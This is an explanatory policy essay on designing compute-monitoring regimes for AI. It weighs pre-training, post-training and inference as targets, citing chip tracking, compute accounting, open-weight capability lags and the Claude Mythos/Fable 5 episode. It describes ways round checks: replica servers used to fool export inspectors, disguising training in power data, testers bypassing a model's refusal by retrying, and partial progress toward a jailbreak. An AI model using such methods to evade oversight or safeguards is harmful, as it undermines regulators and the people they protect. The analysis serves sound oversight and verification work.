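# Which AI activities a compute-monitoring regime should target: pre-training, post-training or inference

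## What a compute-monitoring regime is, and the three activities it could watch

A compute-monitoring regime is a set of national or international rules and checks for tracking AI chips and the work they do. "Compute" is shorthand for that work or for the chips themselves. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors designed for the arithmetic behind modern AI. Developers use thousands of them in data centres to create AI models, and then use much the same chips to run the models for customers.

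Parts of such a regime already exist in American export controls and European law on large models, and researchers have drafted international agreements that would go much further. The purpose is to catch or prevent AI activity that could do harm on a very large scale, such as by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or by producing a system that people cannot control. The regime's designers must decide which activities to look for, because checks that would reliably expose one may miss another entirely. The same chip can be used to train a model initially (pre-training), modify it later (post-training) or run it in everyday use (inference).

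### Why governments would watch chips

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but chips are the easiest to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a lot of power. Governments can deny someone access to chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone who has an algorithm or a trained model can copy it. Computing power is easy to measure and report. Very few firms can make the chips.

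A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude from this concentration that an authority could follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. China's emerging domestic supply chain complicates that conclusion but has not yet overturned it.

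Analysts compare AI chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at that point. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and systems such as those that rank posts and advertisements on social media. A regime that watched only those five developers would therefore probably miss most of the hardware.

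### Locating chips, verifying their use and setting thresholds

Locating chips means knowing where they are and who holds them. Inspectors can visit a data centre and check serial numbers against a register. A cheaper method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from servers at known places, since a quick response puts an upper limit on the distance. Current knowledge is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company, and that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

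Inspectors can also be deceived during a visit. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the smugglers allegedly put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers, so that inspectors would count those in place of the machines already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment runs.

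Even a perfect register of chips would not show what the chips are doing. Most chips that run AI can also train it, as noted in the *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. If a state bans large training runs and an operator insists that its chips only serve customers, somebody has to verify that claim. Verifying use means establishing which activities particular chips are running, so as to tell permitted work from prohibited work. Inspectors might audit logs, re-run a sample of the logged work on trusted machines, or measure power draw and network traffic. The tools for verifying use are less mature than those for finding chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, but places on-chip meters, which would record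 how much computing a chip does, in the research stage.

A threshold, by contrast, is a level of compute set in a rule, and crossing it triggers a duty or a ban. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations; the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds only as a first filter. More training compute tends to mean lower error, which tends to mean greater capability and, in turn, greater risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. The paper argues that closer evaluation of the model should determine which safeguards it ultimately needs.

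Thresholds come in two forms that are easy to confuse. One measures the total operations used to create a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic). The other measures the speed of a group of chips, in FLOP per second, so it applies to possessing the hardware, whatever its owner does with it. The two work together because capping the speed of unmonitored hardware increases the time needed to reach a very large total of operations on it.

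A government can set a compute threshold without inspecting any chips, by requiring developers to calculate and report their own FLOP. How much further it needs to go depends on how much it trusts them to report accurately.

### Who monitors whom

Under a domestic rule, a government monitors companies within its own jurisdiction. It can demand records, punish companies that falsify them, and get help from cloud providers, which rent out chips. Heim and Koessler note that a provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Companies sometimes break the law, but they are usually less determined and less well equipped to deceive than a foreign state, so some of the heavier verification tools would be excessive for a domestic rule.

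Export controls extend the same authority across borders, where it is harder to enforce. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has to find out what happens to controlled chips in countries where it cannot enter buildings freely. Avellar and Grunewald consider having the checks done by the bureau, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by the bureau, though no such accreditation scheme exists yet. They favour relying on the private sector because the bureau has a small budget and outdated technology.

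An agreement between rival states is a harder case. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest picturing the US and Chinese governments, each trying to confirm that the other is keeping a bilateral deal. Verification here means giving one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Neither side could rely on the other's regulator, because the government that would normally enforce the rules may be the one suspected of breaking them, and it can use intelligence services and skilled engineers to defeat the checks.

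*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, sets out one possible deal. Each state polices the companies on its own soil, and a joint technical body coordinates inspections. The United States and China also keep their own parallel intelligence efforts, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors must both be physically present to approve training runs above a certain size. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will not like foreign inspectors near their computers, so the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, poses a separate diplomatic problem. The draft cites a nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan accepts international inspection of its nuclear facilities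 through a special arrangement even though it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A treaty or statute has to say precisely which activity it covers, and Article II of the MIRI draft offers workable definitions. They start from the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises these numbers. Developers normally do this with gradient-based methods, which adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error, but the definition also covers any other search or learning method.

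Pre-training is the training run that first optimises a model's weights on large datasets, so that the model learns general patterns before it is adapted to a particular task or field. Any training done before that adaptation counts as pre-training, even if it uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to its scores.

Post-training is a training run that follows a model's pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and most of the reinforcement learning that developers do today. The draft also counts any training of a model created before the agreement takes effect as post-training, however extensive that training is. It does so because nobody can stop people from running the many older models whose weights developers have already published, but an authority might still stop people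 from modifying them heavily.

Article II does not define inference. Its closest entry, on the methods used to create frontier models, covers post-training but leaves out methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. That boundary fits well with the usual meaning of inference, which is running a trained model to produce outputs while its weights stay fixed.

Training differs from inference in that it changes the model's weights. A user can give a model a long document and have it work on a problem for an hour without changing the weights, while a developer who trains the model on that document for one minute changes them, if only slightly. Reinforcement learning involves both, since the model first generates attempts and the developer then updates the weights. By the accounting in *sGPO* (2026), generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the update takes 6.

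The technical line between training and inference does not separate safe work from dangerous work. A model can often get better results without any change to its weights by using more compute on each answer, a practice called inference scaling.

### How much compute each activity takes

The figures 2 and 6 come from counting. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To process one token, a model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. This is the forward pass, and inference consists of nothing else. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the resulting rule of thumb for training, and researchers still charge the same rates in recent work such as *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency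 of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026):

- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Both are approximations that leave out some of the computation relating each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text. For models that use only part of their network on each token, the relevant parameter count is the active parameters, not the total.

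The example here is a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, but chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. At 40%, one H100 delivers about 396 trillion useful operations a second.

| Activity | Tokens | FLOP | Time on H100s at 40% utilisation |
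|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 4,600 chips for 40 days |
| Fine-tuning | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | about 12 chip-days |
| One answer | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | about a third of a second of one chip |

The pre-training run takes about 184,000 chip-days, 15,000 times as much as the fine-tuning, because it uses 15,000 times as many tokens. On a cluster of 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, the pre-training would take more than 31 years and the fine-tuning about 18 hours. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 80 times more than the pre-training run in this example.

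The last row of the table measures arithmetic, not waiting time, and excludes the work of reading the question. Generating text is usually slower than the arithmetic implies because the chip must fetch the weights from memory for each new token. Operators make up for this by serving many users at once.

Although a single answer uses little compute, the total across all users is large. It would take 45 billion such answers to match the compute used in the pre-training run. Google alone has reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). That figure very likely includes both the text users send and the text they get back. If the 70-billion-parameter model handled all of that traffic, it would match its own pre-training compute in a little over ten hours and occupy about 425,000 H100s at the same utilisation.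 The real load could be much higher or lower, since Google uses models of various sizes. Worldwide traffic is perhaps 5 billion tokens a second and has been growing about tenfold a year. In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Heim said that a larger model needs more computing power to run as well as to train, a fact he thinks went underreported for years.

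## How the availability of dangerous capabilities decides what to monitor

Pre-training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors have a fair chance of finding it. Finding it helps only while the danger depends on somebody doing the pre-training. If anyone can already download a model that would help them build a weapon, a ban on new training runs will not stop them from using it. Scher and Thiergart start from this point in an appendix on which compute a regime needs to monitor, and conclude that the target depends on which dangerous capabilities people can already get.

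### The argument, premise by premise

The appendix makes the argument in a few sentences and leaves some steps unstated. With those filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A regime should choose what to monitor by how much each activity could contribute to serious harm.
2. Harm from a model requires a sequence of steps: pre-training, sometimes post-training, and then inference.
3. Blocking a step that nobody has completed prevents the harm. Blocking a repeat of a completed step does not, if the people who would misuse the result already have it.
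4. Earlier steps usually take more compute, which makes them easier to monitor.
5. The regime should therefore monitor the earliest step through which the risk must still pass.

Scher and Thiergart think the step to monitor is pre-training if nobody has built a dangerous model. If generally capable models exist but lack the dangerous skill, it may be post-training. If a dangerous model is widely available, inference might be the only step left to monitor. They hope the world is still in the first case.

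GLM-5.3, an August 2026 model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is an example of the post-training case. According to its model card, it has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. A regime that checked only pre-training would have missed the change.

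The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a completed step no longer matters, because the step is complete only for those who have the result. When one company finishes a dangerous model, its rivals still have to train their own, and the company may later train a more dangerous one. So a regime that starts to monitor inference can rarely stop monitoring pre-training.

In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Barnett makes a stricter version of the argument, counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop a model that would, or be modified to do either. By that definition, a capable model that lacks only the final skill is already dangerous, so its inference needs monitoring from the day it exists. The two versions differ over whether inspectors could reliably catch the modification. If they could,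 people might safely go on using the original model, but if the modification takes too little compute to detect, Barnett's definition is safer.

Both versions favour acting early. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A regime that has to control the model's use must therefore track far smaller groups of chips than one that only has to prevent its creation.

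### Four degrees of availability

Scher and Thiergart count a model as widely available if people can either download it or use it through a public API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to a model running on someone else's machines. A regime has very different powers in these two cases, so it is more useful to distinguish four degrees of availability and to assess the availability of each dangerous capability separately.

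| Availability | What a regime can still control | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet built | Whether anyone builds it | Pre-training, or post-training if a suitable base model exists |
| Held by its developer | Use inside the developer's data centres, copying of the weights, and training by others | The developer's inference, and everyone's training |
| Offered through an interface | Who may use it and for what, and whether the service continues | Inference at the developer and its cloud providers, and everyone's training |
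| Downloadable | The hardware that can run it, where anyone can find it | Inference on all such hardware, and training of anything worse |

Barnett thinks other states could not verify that a developer had deleted a dangerous model, so deletion would not return the world to the first row. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. Even an honest developer would struggle to prove that no copies remained. Barnett therefore wants any developer with such a model to face, at a minimum, inference monitoring and surveillance to make sure the weights do not leave.

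A developer that offers a model through an interface keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents. It can filter requests, keep records, ban customers and shut the service down, and a government can use all of these powers by giving orders to one company. However, customers can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a rival model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reports large-scale attempts at distillation and screens requests for it. A capability that people can reach only through an interface may therefore reappear in weights that anyone can download.

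A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that filters, monitoring and bans all work by controlling access to the model, and a person with a private copy does not need the developer to grant access. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers did not need to reverse it, because when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

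Recalling the weights is no more practical, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on. The download page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in one month. The last chance to keep the model from the public was before Z.ai published the weights. The company had held them back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

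### How capabilities spread

Capabilities also spread without any release, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here *i* is the money spent on training compute, fₕ converts money into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance, *p*. Over time, better chips raise the output of fₕ and better algorithms raise the output of fₐ. The spending needed to reach a given level of performance therefore falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of spending also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

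When a capability appears only above a certain level of model performance, the largest investor reaches it first. As efficiency improves, a mid-sized company can reach it too, and eventually so can an individual. By then the largest investor has newer capabilities that the others lack. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a regime may be able to concentrate on the largest users of compute if it is concerned with the most capable models at any given time, but that it has to monitor smaller and smaller users every year if it is concerned with a fixed capability, such as help with a particular weapon.

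How quickly a monitoring regime must widen its coverage depends on the rate of progress. The usual figure for algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the pre-training compute required for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute required fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3 across the interval). Scher and Thiergart round the figure to three. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken roughly 1,000 in 2024. They add a factor of about 1.3 a year for cheaper hardware, so the cost of training falls by a factor of nearly four a year.

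Newer estimates extend much higher. Barnett cites a fall in compute by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the recent trend as apparently much faster than threefold a year. Measurements of the performance effect are no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale and finds gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year at a fixed training budget, with a median of about 0.4. Falling prices are a poor substitute for either measure. The price of using a model of fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, but that drop also reflects cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and extra training to make models cheaper to run.

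The range matters a great deal for policy. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 16 H100s performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. The training run for Grok 4 used about 2,500 times as much. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, the cluster could reproduce Grok 4 in a year-long run after about seven years of progress. If it falls sixtyfold a year, less than two years of progress would be enough.

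Small clusters may gain from algorithmic progress more slowly than either figure implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. A rate averaged over increasingly large models therefore overstates what someone with 16 chips would have gained.

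### The lag between closed and open-weight models

The basic version of the model used by Pilz and colleagues assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves, but most people who obtain a capable model download it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would take about four years to catch up through those improvements alone. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. When most people gain a capability therefore depends much more on the decisions of a few well-funded companies to publish their weights than on the falling cost of training.

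Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January on a general index that combines many tests. The gap in index score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag had been around three months in October 2025, according to the dated results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag is longer for hacking, according to the same results. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, matched the score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

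AISI tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 70 short hacking tasks, and it performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months between open-weight and closed models for most of 2025, so open-weight models are catching up on its tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

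The choice of test affects these results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, intentionally or not, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. The gap also varies by task, even within hacking. Z.ai reports that its GLM-5.3 scored slightly above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (84.5 against 83.8) on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, but well below it (54.4 against 78.0) on ExploitBench.

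A lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April, with one of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded. If the lag holds, an open-weight equivalent would appear in October or November 2026. But AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce a jump that large.

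### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In its own tests, AISI directed the model to attack vulnerable networks and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks.

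Hacking at this level could therefore pose a risk without further pre-training at Anthropic. Under the rule, inspectors would have gone to the data centres where the model ran, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services Anthropic used to reach its partners. They would also have kept monitoring training elsewhere, because Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long.

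Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguard sufficient to releasing a public version. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to selected organisations. Fable 5 differs in its classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

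The release complicates the rule because some of the model's capabilities were more available than others. Anyone could pay to use its general coding ability, but its most dangerous hacking skills were restricted for as long as the classifiers worked. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. A regime therefore has to judge the availability of each capability separately, and for a model behind an interface, that availability depends on how well the safeguards work.

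A government can still restrict access to a model that users reach only through an interface. Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to comply. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive itself did not require a general shutdown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Anthropic later restored both models. No government could have restricted access to GLM-5.3 this way once its weights were public.

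Applying the rule leads to sensible monitoring targets at each stage of this episode, but those targets changed within nine weeks. Negotiators who wrote a single target into a treaty would have had to amend it faster than states usually can. They would do better to agree in advance which events add a target, such as a developer finding a given capability in testing.

### Capabilities that nobody knows about until after training

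The weakness of such a trigger is that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. According to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, Anthropic's testers recognised within hours of getting Mythos Preview that it was different, but by then it had already been trained. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, but the model's skill still grew faster than the company expected. Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available.

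A regime cannot rely on test results alone, because by the time they prove that a dangerous model exists, it is too late to act at the pre-training stage. MIRI would ideally limit capabilities directly, but it proposes limits on training FLOP because states can define and enforce those in advance. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so MIRI sets its limits well below the scale of current frontier models. It accepts that these limits could forbid many useful models and that the permitted ones might still be dangerous.

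This favours pre-training as the default target, but monitoring pre-training does nothing about models that people have already downloaded. Someone may yet find a dangerous skill in one of them, or a better way to draw one out. The table's last row would then apply without any new training.

### Danger depends on defences

How dangerous a capability is depends on how well its targets are defended. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was serious until the maintainers fixed it, and is now of little use against an updated machine. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers with the strongest models could use them to prepare defences before weaker developers catch up. They would have until open-weight models match closed ones, so in principle a capability could stop being dangerous before anyone can download a model that has it. The regime would then have no reason to monitor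 inference for that capability.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts his argument with that of a critic, Papadatos, who thinks the benefit is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

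An experiment by Epoch AI supports the critic's point about speed. Software projects often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce. Finding and fixing a flaw doesn't protect users if an attacker can exploit it before they receive the update.

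Defence is harder still in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. When a capability favours the attacker this strongly, a few months' head start helps defenders much less, and the case for preventing the model from being built is stronger.

### Different risks can require different targets at the same time

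In late 2026, people could download AI models with moderately strong hacking skills, while the models with the strongest skills were available only through an interface or to approved users. Monitoring pre-training alone would be too late to address this risk.

Biological risk comes from both general models and specialised tools. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell better than specialised protein models could, despite not being trained for the task. It responded by diverting most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to the weaker model. Specialised tools can need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, or roughly three days on one H100 at the utilisation used above. No realistic limit on pre-training would catch similar tools, which Pilz and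 colleagues think could play a crucial part in weapons development.

Loss of human control depends mostly on models that nobody has built yet, so pre-training remains the natural target. One important exception is a model that can do AI research, because it could improve training algorithms through inference alone. Barnett argues that this would undermine the limits on pre-training. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic at first covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then withdrew the policy after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

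What a regime monitors depends on which risk its designers fear most. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty mainly to prevent an AI takeover. They consider existing models safe in that respect, so the treaty restricts new training but lets people keep using those models. MIRI also acknowledges that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. A government more worried about those weapons could accept the same argument about availability and still conclude that it should monitor the use of existing models now.

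## Why pre-training is the easiest activity to verify

Six claims support the view that inspectors can verify a limit on pre-training more easily than a limit on post-training or inference. Pre-training uses more compute than any other single effort, and it occupies many chips for weeks. The chips have to be close together because they constantly exchange data. Few organisations can pay for pre-training, and the developer can estimate its size beforehand. Finally, a regime that stops pre-training acts before a dangerous model exists. All six claims describe ordinary frontier training fairly well, but several have become less accurate since 2023, and a state that wanted to cheat would try to make them less accurate still.

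### The largest single effort

Size matters because of how an operator would prove that it had followed the rules. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre records what its chips have done and inspectors check the record. The inspectors need to confirm only enough of the chips' hours that a forbidden run could not fit into the remainder.

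Suppose inspectors want to know what a site with 10,000 H100s did over 60 days, a total of 600,000 chip-days. At 40% utilisation, a pre-training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 293,000 chip-days, so inspectors can rule it out once they have accounted for a little over half of the site's time. A post-training run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 2,900 chip-days, so they would have to account for 99.5% of the site's time to rule it out. A small fine-tuning run of 12 chip-days would be smaller than the rounding error in these figures.

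The margin is smaller in practice. An operator that gets more work out of its chips needs fewer chip-days, and one with several sites can divide the run among them. Declared figures are also imprecise. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator honestly declares as 10²⁵ FLOP might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. Scher and Thiergart point out that the discrepancy could conceal other work.

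Pre-training's share of training compute has also shrunk. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind put it at 90–99% when the EU was drafting its AI Act. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Developers have since expanded reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. Its compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, compared with four to five times a year for pre-training, and Epoch AI thought it could soon make up most of the total. That growth has to slow once reasoning training occupies most of a developer's chips. Inspectors using compute accounting could find a post-training run as large as pre-training about as easily, but they would miss smaller runs.

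### Many chips, usually for weeks

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, on 16,384 H100s. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, mostly because of faulty chips or memory. A run like this needs a large building, a steady supply of power and people on hand to replace parts, so satellites, inspectors and informers have weeks to detect it.

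The lower a regime sets its limit on training compute, the faster a developer could exceed it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on training runs in their draft treaty, in under three hours. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy those chips for about two months. An inspector who visited once a month would have a good chance of catching the Grok-sized run but could easily miss the shorter one. A strict limit therefore requires continuous monitoring of large sites, even for pre-training.

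### Chips that work in step

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and process different pieces of the data. Each group calculates changes to the weights from its own piece. The groups then average their results and make the same change to every copy. No group can start the next step until all of them have finished, so a single slow chip can delay the entire run.

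A full set of changes to a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take about three hours, whereas a training step in a data centre can take about a second. Avraham and colleagues explain that developers rely on links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second with delays of a few millionths of a second, and arrange the work so that the chips that communicate most have the fastest links.

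Chips used for pre-training have to share weight changes with each other, so developers usually put them in one place, but in 2023 Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres, using its own fast network between them. Chips that run inference for different groups of users have no weight changes to share, and inspectors could look for that difference in network traffic.

Verifiers could also look for signs of a training run in a data centre's electricity use. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results, so power use during training rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts, using a power meter that the operator does not control. In tests on five-minute samples of simulated data, the detector identified at least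 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small training experiments, disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93–267%. These results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the detector on measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar cycle can trigger false alarms.

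### Cost, planning and timing

At 2025 prices, the chips for the Llama run would have cost roughly $500 million. Few companies can spend that much, and those that can are easy to identify. Heim and Koessler argue that a rule based on training compute has the further advantage of mostly sparing small developers, because compute is linked to cost.

However, a growing number of organisations can afford a run of a given size. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Cost is also a weak barrier for governments. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on an AI project and possibly billions more to defeat the checks on it.

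A developer has to plan a large pre-training run in detail, including the number of parameters and the amount of data. It can therefore estimate the FLOP in advance, and a regulator can apply a limit before the run begins. Post-training compute is harder to estimate in advance. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving it out of the count, partly because many developers may fine-tune the same model, and somebody would have to measure its compute again each time.

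A pre-training run of a given size needs a fairly predictable amount of hardware, so even when a developer hides a run and files no estimate for it, investigators know roughly how many missing chips would be cause for concern.

Stopping a dangerous model's pre-training run before it finishes keeps the model from becoming available, so nobody has to monitor its use. If the run lasts for weeks, inspectors can discover it halfway through and still prevent its completion, provided they also secure the partly trained copies.

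### How large a site must be before others can find it

The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements about detection with their estimates of how quickly each site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The time estimates assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. The power figures extrapolate from Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 5,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 6 megawatts (MW), or 1.2 kilowatts per chip.

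| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | Chance of finding it | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | Hard to hide | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | Intelligence services can probably find it | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.12 MW | May be quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Likely to be difficult | 2 years |

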